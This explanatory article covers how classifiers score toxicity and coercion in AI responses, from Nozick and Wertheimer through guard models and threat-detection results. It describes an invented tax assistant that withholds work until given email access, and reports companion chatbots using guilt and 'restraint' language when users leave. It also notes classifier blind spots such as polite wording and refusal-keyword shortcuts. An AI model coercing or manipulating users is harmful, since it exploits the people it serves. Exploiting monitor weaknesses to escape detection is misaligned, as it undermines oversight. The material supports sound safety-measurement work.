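# Estimating toxicity and coercion in AI model responses with probabilistic classifiers

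## What are toxicity, coercion and a harm score?

Companies that build language models cannot read everything their models write, so they often have a second model score it. This second model, called a classifier, takes a response (the text a language model returns to a user's prompt) and estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that it is harmful in a particular way. Researchers have scored toxicity, which is roughly abusive language, this way for years. Coercion is roughly getting one's way by threatening bad consequences, and it has no standard classifier. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026), a study of how AI agents sway one another, notes that researchers have mostly discussed AI coercion as a hypothetical and have rarely tested for it.

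Toxicity and coercion can occur separately, as two invented responses show. A user asks an AI assistant to look over a job application, and it replies: "This is pathetic. Only an idiot would send this to an employer." Another user is halfway through a tax return with an assistant, on the night the return is due, when it writes: "I'd be delighted to finish this in time. First, please give me access to your email account. If you would rather not, I quite understand, and I will leave the return as it is." The first response is toxic but not coercive, since nothing happens to a user who ignores the insult. The second is polite, but it is coercive because a user who refuses may miss the deadline.

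### Toxicity

The best-known definition of toxicity comes from Perspective API, a free service for scoring online comments that will close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. Perspective API's *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online* defines toxicity as any "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable comment that is likely to make someone leave a discussion". This definition depends on a comment's likely effect on a conversation, regardless of whether the comment is true or dangerous. It suits a comment section better than a chat with an assistant, which has no other participants to drive away.

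Other instruments define toxicity differently, so a toxicity score is hard to interpret without knowing which definition was used. *CausalDetox* (2026) gave its raters, the people who label text for harm, a list that includes threats, harassment and the glorification of violence. *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation* (2026) used an LLM judge, a general language model prompted to rate responses against written criteria. The criteria also included overtly sexual content and biased statements about protected groups. Politely worded erotica could therefore count as toxic for that judge but not under Perspective's definition.

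Several of these lists include threats, so openly menacing coercion already counts as toxicity. The tax response does not, and separate threat categories don't seem to cover it either, because an unfinished tax return is not violence. Perspective has a separate threat score, which *aiXamine* (2025), a platform for testing language models, describes as covering stated intentions to cause harm, injury or violence. Both threat categories in OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) require violence or serious harm, and the classifier it describes has no category for coercion or manipulation.

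### Coercion

Kiener's *Coercion*, an article in the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defines coercion as the control of someone's actions through force or threats. Most of the modern discussion goes back to a 1969 article by Robert Nozick. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified form of Nozick's analysis, with six conditions: (1) the coercer aims to keep someone from taking an action; (2) the coercer makes a claim to that person; (3) the claim is that if the person takes the action, the coercer will bring about a consequence that makes acting less attractive to them than not acting; (4) the person finds the claim credible; (5) the person does not take the action; and (6) they refrain partly to make the consequence less likely. In the tax case, the action is keeping the email account private, and the consequence is the abandoned return.

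The last two conditions concern what the user does next, so a scorer cannot check them from the response alone. Most theorists agree with Nozick that a threat which fails is only attempted coercion. Others, including Grant Lamond, treat coercion as a technique that someone can use without success. A classifier that sees only the text can at best detect coercion in Lamond's sense, which is pressure that narrows someone's choices by threatening or imposing a penalty for refusing, whether or not the person complies.

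It is harder to tell a threat from an offer. A travel agent who says "no payment, no holiday" makes a proposal of the same form as the tax response, but nobody calls that coercion. The usual answer is that a threat would leave the person worse off than some baseline, while an offer would not, but the result depends on the baseline chosen. In Nozick's test case, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes one morning to skip the beating in return for a favour. The proposal looks like an offer compared with what normally happens, because the slave would gain, but it is plainly a threat compared with what ought to happen.

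Alan Wertheimer's 1987 book, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as the standard work, adds a two-part test to the moral baseline. To be coercive, a proposal must leave the person worse off than they ought to be if they refuse, and it must leave them no reasonable choice but to give in. If the user has paid for a finished tax return and has no other way to file tonight, the tax response meets both parts. If the assistant is a free trial whose terms ask for email access, and the user could file by hand in twenty minutes, it probably meets neither. Kiener reports that some theorists also consider a proposal illegitimate when the demand has no proper connection to the penalty, as in blackmail. That would count against a request for someone's whole inbox, but not against a request for their income figures. Others leave morality out of the definition, so a police officer who says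 "drop the gun or I will shoot" is also using coercion, though it is justified.

The response might not mention any of these facts (the payment, the alternatives, the terms of service). The wording of an insult usually contains more of the evidence needed to judge it, which is probably one reason why people built classifiers for toxicity first.

Warnings and bluffs help to mark the boundary of coercion. "If you miss the deadline, the tax office will fine you" is a warning because the speaker doesn't control the fine. Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, contrasts threats with warnings of this sort. Views differ on whether a bluff can coerce. *Inter-Agent Influence* follows the strategist Thomas Schelling in holding that coercion needs "the power to hurt", without which a threat is only a persuasive remark about consequences. Nozick requires only that the victim find the threat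 credible. So if a chatbot with no outside connections threatens to report a user to the police, it cannot coerce anyone on Schelling's view, but on Nozick's it can coerce a user who believes it.

### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

The tax assistant could have asked for access to the inbox in other ways. "Your receipts are probably in there, and I could look for deductions you missed" gives the user a reason to weigh. "After all the work I've put in tonight, it hurts that you don't trust me" is meant to make the user feel guilty, and "The tax office requires me to check your inbox" is a lie.

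Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026) classify such cases for AI systems in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*. Rational persuasion offers facts and sound reasons and leaves the person free to reject them. Manipulation deliberately bypasses or weakens a person's capacity to reason. Deception is manipulation that works by planting false beliefs. Coercion differs from all of these because it forcibly restricts the person's choices. The philosopher Joseph Raz, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018), wrote that coercion interferes with a person's options, whereas manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions".

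The line between manipulation and coercion is not always clear. Some philosophers count pressure as a form of manipulation, and place manipulation on a scale between rational persuasion, which exerts no pressure, and coercion, which exerts the most. Emotional blackmail is hard to classify because someone who threatens to sulk or to withdraw a friendship is imposing a penalty, yet most people would call it manipulation. A companion chatbot's message "if you log off now, things won't be the same between us tomorrow" is a borderline case that two careful raters could well label differently.

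As with coercion, an attempt at manipulation does not always have the intended effect. In experiments with 10,101 participants, Akbulut and colleagues found that how often a model used manipulative cues did not consistently predict whether it succeeded in changing people's beliefs or behaviour. A classifier given only the responses can count these cues but cannot measure their effect on people.

### Harm scores and thresholds

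A harm score is a number between 0 and 1 that a probabilistic classifier gives a response for one kind of harm. The classifier computes it from patterns learned from examples that people have labelled. Some other classifiers return only a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic". Many services return several scores at once, one per category, so the same response can score high for insult and low for threat.

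Services and researchers differ on what probability a harm score represents. *aiXamine* interprets a Perspective score of 0.7 to mean that seven out of ten human moderators would call the text toxic. OpenAI's moderation guide describes its scores as the model's confidence that the text contains content in the category. This is vaguer than a prediction about moderators, which one can check by asking ten of them.

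To act on a score, someone has to choose a threshold above which a response is flagged as harmful. There is no natural value for it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020), an early and influential test of toxicity in language models, used 0.5. *ThreatCore* (Bruni, Bardazzi and Tesconi, 2026), a study of threat detection, used 0.7. The comment tool in Coral Project's *Toxic Comments* defaults to 0.8. If a comment scores above that, the commenter gets a warning and a chance to rewrite it, and if the rewrite also scores above 0.8, it goes to a moderator.

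A high score means that the classifier rates the text as likely to belong to the category, but the text can still be mild. Google's *Safety settings*, the guide to the filters on its Gemini models, compares "The robot punched me" with "The robot slashed me up". The first sentence might get the higher probability of being unsafe, although many readers would find the second worse. Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a version of Gemini that returns probability and severity separately. In a sample output, one response scores 0.95 for the probability of dangerous content and 0.43 for its severity. The same response scores 0.11 for the probability of hate speech and 0.28 for its severity, so neither number is a rescaling of the other.

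People often confuse likelihood with severity, partly because both can be scored from 0 to 1. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) tells readers to interpret toxicity scores as a perceived likelihood, then uses them to sort texts by severity. The LLM judge in *TriEval* (2026) returns a decimal that looks like a probability, but its prompt defines 0.5 as "moderately harmful" and 1.0 as extremely toxic, which makes it a severity scale. A keyword rule runs before the judge and assigns 0.05 to any text containing a phrase typical of refusals, such as "I'm sorry", so an insult that opens with "I'm sorry, but" would never reach the judge.

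### Checking a classifier against people

To find out how good the flags are, researchers have raters label a sample of responses and compare. The human label, often a majority vote, is the reference label. Suppose that raters and a classifier have both gone through the same 1,000 responses, with these invented results:

| | Harmful (reference label) | Harmless (reference label) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
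| Flagged | 40 | 20 | 60 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 930 | 940 |
| Total | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

The harm rate is the share of responses that are harmful under the reference label (50 of 1,000, or 5%). Recall is the share of harmful responses that the classifier flags (40 of 50, or 80%). Precision is the share of flagged responses that are harmful (40 of 60, or 67%). The false-positive rate is the share of harmless responses that the classifier flags (20 of 950, or 2.1%).

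Those last two figures describe the same 20 mistakes, and quoting only one can mislead. Harmless responses outnumber harmful ones by 19 to 1, so even with a false-positive rate of 2%, a third of the flagged responses are harmless.

Plain agreement is misleading here too. Classifier and raters agree on 970 responses out of 1,000, or 97%, which sounds superb until one notices that a classifier that never flagged anything would agree on 950. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by asking how much agreement chance alone would produce. If the classifier had scattered its 60 flags at random, both sides would say "harmful" for 0.05 × 0.06 = 0.003 of responses and "harmless" for 0.95 × 0.94 = 0.893, which makes 0.896 in all. Kappa is the agreement beyond that, as a share of the most there could be:

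(0.970 − 0.896) / (1 − 0.896) = 0.71

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The classifier that never flags scores 0. Kappa can also measure agreement between two people. The two annotators who relabelled threats for Bruni and colleagues reached 0.91.

Moving the threshold reduces one kind of error but increases the other. A lower threshold might catch 46 of the 50 harmful responses but also flag 60 harmless ones, which raises recall to 92% and lowers precision to 43%. Bruni and colleagues had the opposite result when they applied their 0.7 threshold to Perspective's threat score. For explicit threats, precision was 0.96 and recall was 0.22, so nearly all the flags were correct, but the classifier missed nearly four in five threats.

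### Who uses the scores

Researchers use harm scores to compare models. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) gave several models toxic and harmless prompts and scored the outputs with Perspective, much as Gehman and colleagues had done in 2020 with GPT-2, GPT-3 and others. A classifier can make a fair number of mistakes and still rank the models correctly, as long as it errs about equally on all of them.

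Developers can also use scores to choose training data. Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 further on documents with low toxicity scores, then had it continue each of their non-toxic prompts 25 times. The chance that at least one of the 25 continuations was toxic fell from 0.48 to 0.23. Perspective also supplied the scores for this test, so the result shows that the model wrote less text that Perspective scores as toxic, which may not match what readers would consider toxic.

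A single error matters most when classifiers are used to block responses, because each error affects a particular user. Google's filters can stop a Gemini response before anyone sees it, but the adjustable filters are off by default in Gemini 2.5 and later models. OpenAI returns moderation scores alongside a generated response and advises developers to treat them as signals for their own policy rather than as automatic blocks, since even a refusal can be flagged if it discusses the harmful thing it is refusing. Conversation AI, the project behind Perspective, recommended against using its own models for automated moderation because they "make too many errors".

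## How does a classifier turn a response into a probability?

Most harm scores start out as a logit, a number with no upper or lower limit. The sigmoid function then squeezes the logit into the range from 0 to 1:

σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

A logit of 0 becomes a probability of 0.5, a logit of 2 becomes 0.88, and a logit of −2 becomes 0.12. Classifiers differ mainly in how they compute a logit from text, which affects what they cost to run, whether users can access the probabilities, and how easily someone can adapt them to a harm like coercion.

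### A text encoder with one output per harm

Perspective API and Detoxify, a free software library from the company Unitary, both use a text encoder, a neural network that converts a text into a list of numbers. Take the invented reply to the job applicant: "This is pathetic. Only an idiot would send this to an employer." An encoder like Detoxify's scores it in these steps:

1. It cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up an embedding, a list of numbers, for each one.
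2. Layer after layer, it adjusts each token's embedding in light of the other tokens. "Idiot" ends up with different numbers here than in "I felt like an idiot".
3. It condenses the result into a single list of numbers, h, for the whole text, often by taking the embedding of a marker placed at the front.
4. For each harm k, it multiplies h by a set of learned weights, w, and adds a constant, b. The sum is the logit.
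5. It applies the sigmoid, so that the score is p_k = σ(w_k · h + b_k).

Each harm has its own weights and sigmoid, so the scores don't have to add up to 1. The reply might get 0.98 for toxicity, 0.95 for insult and 0.01 for threat. The labels on Unitary's *unbiased-toxic-roberta* page, which describes one of Detoxify's models, include these three as well as obscenity and identity attacks, but not coercion.

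Perspective's newer model doesn't use a fixed list of tokens. As Lees, Sorensen and colleagues (2022) describe in *A New Generation of Perspective API*, it starts from the bytes that encode each character and learns how to group them. This helps with misspellings such as "1d!ot", which a fixed vocabulary would break into odd fragments. When the researchers replaced letters in English comments with lookalikes, every model they tested got worse, but theirs held up best. They launched it in December 2021 for ten new languages and left the existing languages, including English, on their older models for the time being. In 2020, Gehman and colleagues noted that Perspective was still using a convolutional network, an older design that detects patterns in short runs of neighbouring words.

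Developers train an encoder in two stages. In the first, it learns about language in general by filling in gaps in ordinary text. For Perspective's newer model, half of this text came from web pages and half from a collection of about 4.6 billion comments and messages. In the second stage, the encoder learns from human labels. Lees and colleagues had 38 million labelled records, most of them in English. Unitary took published networks that had already been through the first stage, such as BERT and RoBERTa, and trained them on comments that Jigsaw had released for three public competitions. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) used Detoxify's "unbiased" model to score text written by language models, and they report that it learned from nearly 2 million labelled comments.

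The labels are votes. VentureBeat's *Jigsaw releases data set to spur development of AI* reports that 3 to 10 raters saw most comments in one of these data sets, and that the aim was to predict how likely an individual is to find a comment toxic. Suppose 7 raters out of 10 call a comment toxic, so that the target t is 0.7. Training then adjusts the network to reduce the cross-entropy loss:

loss = −[t × ln(p) + (1 − t) × ln(1 − p)]

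The loss is smallest when the score p equals t, the share of raters who applied the label. If t is 0.7 and the network currently gives 0.9, training lowers the logit in proportion to p − t, or 0.2, and the adjustment shrinks as the score nears 0.7. If a developer first rounds the votes to a majority label, t becomes 1 and training moves the same comment's score towards 1. A score of 0.7 can therefore mean different things from two encoders trained on the same raters' votes.

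### A guard model that answers "safe" or "unsafe"

A guard model is a language model that developers have trained to write a verdict. It receives the conversation together with an instruction, which usually lists the categories of harm, and computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary as a candidate for the next word. Liu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *On Calibration of LLM-Based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation*, give the usual way to turn this into a probability, which is to keep the logits of the two label tokens and ignore the rest:

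P(unsafe) = e^(z_unsafe) / (e^(z_safe) + e^(z_unsafe))

If "safe" has a logit of 2.0 and "unsafe" has 0.5, then e^2.0 is 7.39 and e^0.5 is 1.65, so

P(unsafe) = 1.65 / (7.39 + 1.65) = 0.18

The sigmoid of 0.5 − 2.0 gives the same answer, because only the gap between the two logits matters.

This step, called renormalisation, hides how likely the guard was to write either label. If a strange input leaves "safe" with 0.41% of the total probability and "unsafe" with 0.09%, the formula still returns 0.18, even though the other 99.5% goes to words that are not verdicts. Anyone using these scores would do well to check first that the two labels hold most of the total probability.

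Some guards have more than two labels. Qwen3Guard's labels are "Safe", "Controversial" and "Unsafe", according to Mozilla.ai's documentation page *Qwen3Guard*, so the probability of harm depends on how "Controversial" is counted. With hypothetical probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for the three labels, the probability of harm is 0.1 if "Controversial" counts as safe and 0.4 if it counts as unsafe. *PGuard* (2026), which introduces another guard, counts it as unsafe when testing Qwen3Guard.

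Most of the guards that researchers used for comparison in 2026 date from 2025. *TRACE* (2026), a safety benchmark for reasoning models, lists these among others:

| Guard model | Parameters (billions) | Year | Explains its verdict | Accepts custom harm categories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 4 (Meta) | 12 | 2025 | No | No |
| Qwen3Guard (Qwen) | 0.6, 4 or 8 | 2025 | No | No |
| Nemotron Safety Guard v3 (NVIDIA) | 8 | 2025 | No | Yes |
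| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (OpenAI) | 20 | 2025 | Yes | Yes |
| YuFeng-XGuard | 0.6 or 8 | 2026 | Yes | Yes |

*PGuard* (November 2026) still uses Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and YuFeng-XGuard for comparison. *BELLS-O* (2026), a comparison of safety filters, also tested IBM's Granite Guardian 3.3. *UniGuard* (2026) adds DynaGuard-8B and PolicyGuard-4B, two models trained to detect violations of a policy.

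### An LLM judge that averages its ratings

An LLM judge can score a response on a rating scale. Using only the rating it writes discards information, because a judge that gives 1 slightly more probability than 2 writes the same "1" as a judge that gives 1 all the probability.

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Video-SafetyBench*, a safety test for models that take video as input, keep that information. They prompt Qwen2.5-72B to rate the harmfulness of a written response from 1 to 5, then take the logits of the five number tokens and convert them into probabilities that add up to 1. The score, which they call RJScore, is the average of the ratings weighted by these probabilities. If the ratings 1 to 5 have probabilities of 0.50, 0.20, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05, then

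RJScore = 1 × 0.50 + 2 × 0.20 + 3 × 0.15 + 4 × 0.10 + 5 × 0.05 = 2.0

The judge's single most likely rating is 1, so the average has picked up some suspicion that the written answer would have hidden.

RJScore is an average position on a severity scale, not a probability, even when it is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, which here gives (2.0 − 1) / 4 = 0.25. One could get a probability from the same numbers by adding the chances of a 4 and a 5, which come to 0.15. The average also gives the same score to cases that a moderator might want to keep apart. A judge that assigns 100% to 2 produces 2.0, and so does one that assigns 75% to 1 and 25% to 5.

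The researchers turned RJScore into a decision by choosing the threshold that best matched human labels. They had 40 people with AI expertise label 1,132 pairs of queries and responses, with at least three people labeling each pair, and took the majority vote. Qwen's plain verdicts agreed with the majority vote 88.4% of the time, and thresholded RJScore agreed 91.0%. The false-positive rate fell from 18.4% to 12.3%, while the share of harmful responses missed rose from 4.7% to 5.8%. Some of the gain in agreement may come from tuning the threshold rather than averaging, because the comparison changes both.

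### Scoring the text under each label

Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Reconstructed*, turn the guard model's task around. Their system, LLaDA-Guard, starts from each label in turn and measures how predictable the text is given that label. The logit is the difference between the two results, called a log-likelihood ratio:

s = log p(response | prompt, unsafe) − log p(response | prompt, safe)

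The classifier uses a masked diffusion language model, which can fill in hidden words anywhere in a text, whereas an ordinary language model writes from left to right. The classifier places the label "unsafe" beside the conversation, hides about 15% of the response's tokens at random, and computes the probability of each hidden token from everything still visible. It adds up the logarithms of these probabilities, scales the sum to the length of the whole response, and averages the results over three random choices of hidden tokens. It then repeats the process with the label "safe".

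Suppose the response's log-likelihood is −40.0 under "unsafe" and −38.5 under "safe". Then s is −1.5, and the sigmoid gives 0.18, as in the guard example. The response is e^1.5, or about 4.5, times as likely under "safe" as under "unsafe".

Bayes' rule justifies the sigmoid here only if harmful and harmless responses are equally common. On that assumption, a response with s = 1.5 has a 0.82 probability of being harmful. If just 5% of responses are harmful, we have to add ln(0.05 / 0.95), or −2.94, to s, which lowers the probability to 0.19.

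Lek and colleagues trained the system on 40,000 labelled prompts and responses. One part of the loss rewards the model for scoring the correct label above the other, and another rewards it for predicting the text well under the correct label. The second part is meant to make the model account for the whole text, whereas an ordinary guard can rely on just enough clues to pick a label.

To test whether the method helps, they also had the same trained model predict the label directly, as an ordinary guard does. Scoring the text instead raised F1, which combines precision and recall, by 8 to 9 percentage points on two sets of responses but by less than 2 points on three sets of prompts. The test probably favors their method, since they had trained the model to score text, not to predict labels. LLaDA-Guard's average F1 was 84.9, almost the same as the 84.8 of WildGuard, an ordinary guard from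 2024.

### Meaning and surface cues

All of these designs respond to meaning in a limited sense, rather than checking for banned words. A word's effect on the score depends on the words around it, and a sentence can score high without any offensive word in it. In Unitary's *How well can we detoxify comments online?*, Detoxify gives the sentence "Women are not as smart as men" a toxicity score of 91.41%.

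The same article gives a contrasting example. "I am tired of writing this stupid essay" scores 99.70%, but it scores 0.05% without the word "stupid". In logits, removing that word lowers the score from 5.8 to −7.6. The word insults nobody here, so the high score is a mistake that a list of banned words would also have made.

Training allows this because it rewards any pattern that separates the labels. If "stupid" mostly appears in comments that raters called toxic, an encoder can do well by giving the word a lot of weight, and training does little to teach it the exceptions. The encoder also does worse on toxic comments that lack the usual words. Lees and colleagues measured how often a model scores a random toxic comment above a random harmless one. Guessing would give 50%. The larger version of their model did so 97.7% of the time on ordinary English comments, but only 60.7% of the time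 on a set of veiled insults and slights, even after further training on such material.

Guard models have a similar problem. Lek and colleagues took a prompt that asks for a fictional character's credit card details and showed it to several guards a little at a time. The ordinary guards' scores jumped when the phrase "credit card details" appeared, and moving the phrase could reverse the classification. The researchers attribute this to training that concentrates on a single label token and to the left-to-right design, which makes the position of a clue matter more than it should.

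LLaDA-Guard's scores rose more smoothly, but it relies on surface cues too. On a set of harmless prompts that merely sound dangerous, such as "how to kill a mosquito", it wrongly flagged 12%. WildGuard flagged 23%, and the smallest Granite Guardian model flagged 72%. Llama Guard 3, which predicts a label in the ordinary way, flagged only 5%, so the design can't be the whole explanation. (Llama Guard 3 was also weaker than LLaDA-Guard on most of the sets that mixed harmful and harmless texts.)

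Lek and colleagues did not run these tests on a judge like the one RJScore uses. That judge was not trained on safety labels, so it may have learned fewer shortcuts of this kind. But its rating still comes from the probabilities at a single position in the text, and a rubric that mentions insults may well draw the judge's attention to insulting words.

Surface cues may make a coercive response look harmless, as when the tax assistant makes its threat in the language of good customer service ("delighted", "I quite understand").

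### Scoring the prompt along with the response

If the deadline that gives the tax assistant's threat its force appears only in the user's messages, a classifier that receives only the response cannot take it into account. Toxicity can also depend on the prompt. "Yes, all of them" is harmless as an answer to "Are these mushrooms edible?" but not as an answer to "Are immigrants criminals?"

Perspective and Detoxify take a single text as input. A researcher could paste the prompt in front of the response, but an insult from the user would then raise the model's score. Guard models generally classify the prompt and the response separately. Qwen3Guard, for example, classifies the prompt if it receives only the prompt, and the response if it receives both.

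Having both scores makes it possible to estimate what the response adds. Gao, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *SafeRBench*, a safety test for reasoning models, run Llama Guard 3 twice on each harmful query. The first run gives p₁, the unsafe probability of the query alone, and the second gives p₂, the unsafe probability of the query together with the model's answer. The difference is

Δ = p₂ − p₁

If a query scores 0.90 alone and 0.15 with the answer, Δ is −0.75, so the answer has removed most of the risk. A positive Δ would mean the answer had increased the risk. Ideally, p₂ is 0 and Δ equals −p₁. The researchers compare the values of Δ across all the queries with this ideal.

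The subtraction makes sense only if p₂ depends on the response, but the prompt can also affect p₂. Lek and colleagues tested for this by attaching each of 250 safe responses once to a safe prompt and once to an unsafe one, and instructing the guards to judge only the response. A guard that followed this instruction would give the same verdict both times. With the unsafe prompts, however, the share of responses flagged rose by 42 percentage points for Qwen3Guard, 31 for WildGuard, and 6 for LLaDA-Guard. It barely changed for ShieldGemma and NemoGuard, which have separate instructions for judging prompts and responses.

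Llama Guard 3, the guard in *SafeRBench*, fell in between, with its average unsafe probability rising by 0.21 when only the prompt changed. Some of the apparent remaining risk in p₂ may therefore come from the query, and a flawless refusal could look like a partial failure. Anyone planning to score responses in context can first test the guard by swapping the prompts on a few dozen safe responses.

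### Cost, access and new definitions

Encoders take the least computation to run. The smaller of the two networks that Lees and colleagues built has 102 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). In their load tests, it handled 1,000 requests a second on one chip, with a typical wait of 45 milliseconds. The guards in the table are roughly 6 to 200 times as large, and the judge behind RJScore is about 700 times as large. An ordinary guard needs one pass through the network to produce its label probabilities. LLaDA-Guard needs six, three for each label, although they can run in parallel. *PGuard* computes its score from the internal states of the model writing the response, so it doesn't need to run a separate model over the conversation.

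Guards that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict are even more expensive to run. OpenAI's *Technical report Research Preview of gpt-oss-safeguard* warns that the model can be too slow and expensive to run on all of a platform's content. For its internal version, OpenAI uses smaller classifiers to pick out the content worth checking. It also sometimes lets the conversation continue during the check and steps in afterwards if necessary.

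Every formula above also needs the model's logits. Anyone who downloads Detoxify or an open guard model can get them, but a company that offers its model only as an online service decides whether to return them. Liu, Huang and colleagues left commercial moderation services out of their study of guards because they could not simply read the services' scores as probabilities. RJScore uses Qwen rather than GPT-4o partly because GPT-4o is closed, although the two agreed with people about equally often. With a closed judge, one can ask for a rating 20 times and average the answers, which approximates the same figure at 20 times the price. When a guard reasons before giving its verdict, the reasoning has usually determined the label already, so the label probabilities are likely to be close to 0 or 1 even for a borderline response.

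Encoders are the hardest to adapt to a new definition. To add an output to Detoxify, a developer has to collect labelled examples and retrain it, and the same goes for LLaDA-Guard and for guards with fixed categories. With an LLM judge, the developer only has to rewrite the prompt. Similarly, a guard like gpt-oss-safeguard takes its definition from a written policy that the developer supplies.

OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends this approach when a harm is new or changing, when developers have too few examples to train a good classifier, and when speed matters less than an explanation. Coercion seems to fit that description, since developers have no standard set of labelled coercive responses to train on. A developer could paste in Wertheimer's two-part test and have scores the same day. Those scores may not be very good, and OpenAI's technical report cautions that a classifier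 trained for the purpose may still do better on complex risks.

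## How is coercion detected, and how well?

There is no standard classifier for coercion, so the best evidence on how well a model could detect it comes from the related tasks of detecting threats and manipulative tactics. Each task overlaps with coercion but doesn't cover all of it.

### What a scorer has to find

A coercive response is harder to recognise than an insult because it has at least three parts: a demand, a penalty for refusing, and a target who must choose between them. These parts can appear in different sentences or even different messages, and none of them needs a hostile word. In the earlier tax assistant example, "Please give me access to your email account" would be an ordinary request on its own, and "I will leave the return as it is" would be an ordinary way to end a task. They are coercive together because the second is the consequence of refusing the first, and only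 a few mild words ("First", "If you would rather not") express that link.

Each part is also common in harmless responses. Assistants often make demands ("Upload the file first") and warn people about bad consequences ("You'll lose your photos if you reset the phone"). A scorer that relies on only one part will therefore produce many false positives.

The categories in general safety tools don't fit coercion well. OpenAI's moderation categories cover threats only when they involve violence or serious harm. Tan, Igarashi and Echizen (2026), in *Agentic Relationship Harm*, write that general guardrails such as Llama Guard target violence, hate and explicit fraud, and so miss subtler pressure within relationships. They mean the original Llama Guard from 2023. Other guards have different categories, so a developer has to check each guard's definitions.

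### Threats

Threats are the closest thing to coercion that researchers have measured on a large scale. Bruni and colleagues built the ThreatCore dataset because earlier datasets mixed threats with insults and general hostility. They define a threat as a statement that announces harm, injury or punishment, mainly to "intimidate or coerce the target into performing or refraining from a specific action".

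That is nearly a definition of coercion, but the labels in the dataset have looser criteria. An explicit threat openly expresses an intent to harm someone. An implicit threat conveys the same intent without violent words, as "I know which school your children go to" might. Neither label requires a demand, so "He needs to be tortured" counts as an explicit threat.

Two annotators applied these labels to older datasets and found that many comments previously marked as threats did not meet the new definition. Of 1,457 such comments in Jigsaw's data, 1,076 were explicit threats, 56 were implicit threats, and 325 (22%) were not threats. In a set of Telegram replies, 4,510 of 4,658 "judicial threats" (97%) were not threats, and many of those were slogans such as "Lock her up!". The annotators found only 21 threats among 4,088 targeted insults from a third source.

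Some of these changes reflect a stricter definition rather than careless work by the original raters. A classifier trained on the old labels will still learn to treat hostility as a threat. Nearly all of the insults were offensive without threatening anyone, so a toxicity score is also a poor substitute for a threat score.

Bruni and colleagues then tested several systems on the full dataset of 21,764 texts. The non-threats in the last column include hate speech and other abuse as well as harmless messages.

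| System | Explicit threats found | Implicit threats found | Non-threats flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perspective, threshold 0.7 | 22.1% | 0.5% | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 65.1% | 89.1% | 67.8% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 77.0% | 77.7% | 34.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b with role labels | 76.0% | 60.5% | 31.7% |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 73.4% | 45.6% | 14.2% |
| Phi-4 with role labels | 67.4% | 90.6% | 20.5% |

Perspective hardly ever raises a false alarm, but it misses 199 of every 200 implicit threats. The researchers report no results for lower thresholds. The language models find far more threats and also flag far more texts that aren't threats. Llama 3.3 has one of the best figures for implicit threats partly because it calls two-thirds of the non-threats threats as well. (The first two columns slightly understate how well the language models detect threats, because an explicit threat labelled "implicit" counts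 as a miss.)

The best overall result came from Phi-4 with semantic role labelling. Before the classification, a language model identifies who will cause the harm, what they will do, and who will suffer it. Phi-4 then receives these answers along with the text. This raised its macro-F1 (the average F1 over the three classes) from 0.66 to 0.77 and doubled the share of implicit threats it found. The researchers attribute the improvement to the answers, which spell out a harmful intent that the classifier would otherwise have to infer.

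The gain depends on the model. Phi-4 also flagged more non-threats with the extra step, and gpt-oss-20b got worse overall: its macro-F1 fell from 0.72 to 0.69. The researchers could not try the step on GPT-4o-mini or Grok-3 because Microsoft Azure's safety filters blocked the descriptions of harm. Anyone measuring threats through a commercial service may have the same problem.

These figures may not carry over to coercive responses. More than four in five of the implicit threats are synthetic, most of them written by Grok-3, and these may be more uniform than real threats. None of the texts is an assistant's reply to a user. The three blanks also leave out the speaker's demand, so a version for coercion would need a fourth. For the tax assistant, the four answers would be the assistant, abandoning the return, the user, and access to the email account.

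### Coercive language in companion apps

*Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) looked for coercive language in the replies of six companion apps, which offer a chatbot as a friend or partner, when a user says goodbye. GPT-4o played the user. After four exchanges, it sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and the researchers saved the app's reply.

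Two of the study's authors read 200 replies from each app and sorted the manipulative ones into six tactics. Their agreement was at least 0.91 for every app, where 1 is perfect agreement.

In five of the apps, 374 of 1,000 replies (37.4%) were manipulative. The rate ranged from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, is designed for mental wellness and had no manipulative replies. The most common tactic was to make users feel that they were leaving too soon.

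The tactic closest to coercion is "physical or coercive restraint", which means language suggesting that the user can't leave without the chatbot's permission. In one example, the chatbot narrates grabbing the user by the arm and adds, "No, you're not going." This tactic appeared in 13.37% of the manipulative replies. As a share of all goodbyes in the five apps, that is

0.374 × 0.1337 = 0.050

or 5.0%, which is 50 replies out of 1,000. If Flourish is included, the share is 50 out of 1,200, or 4.2%.

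The share of conversations would be lower still, because most users leave without saying goodbye. In logs from three chatbots, De Freitas and colleagues found a farewell in 11.5% to 23.2% of conversations. If users of the five apps said goodbye equally often, this kind of reply would appear in about 0.6% to 1.2% of conversations. This estimate is rough because users of different apps behave differently, and the apps might reply differently to real people than to GPT-4o.

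Most of these 50 replies are probably coercive only in wording, since a chatbot can't physically restrain anyone and the user can close the app. But the coders were looking for attempts to keep a user talking, so their categories would miss an assistant that politely withholds a tax return. The 5% is therefore an estimate of how often these apps use the language of restraint when someone leaves, and the overall rate of coercion could be higher or lower.

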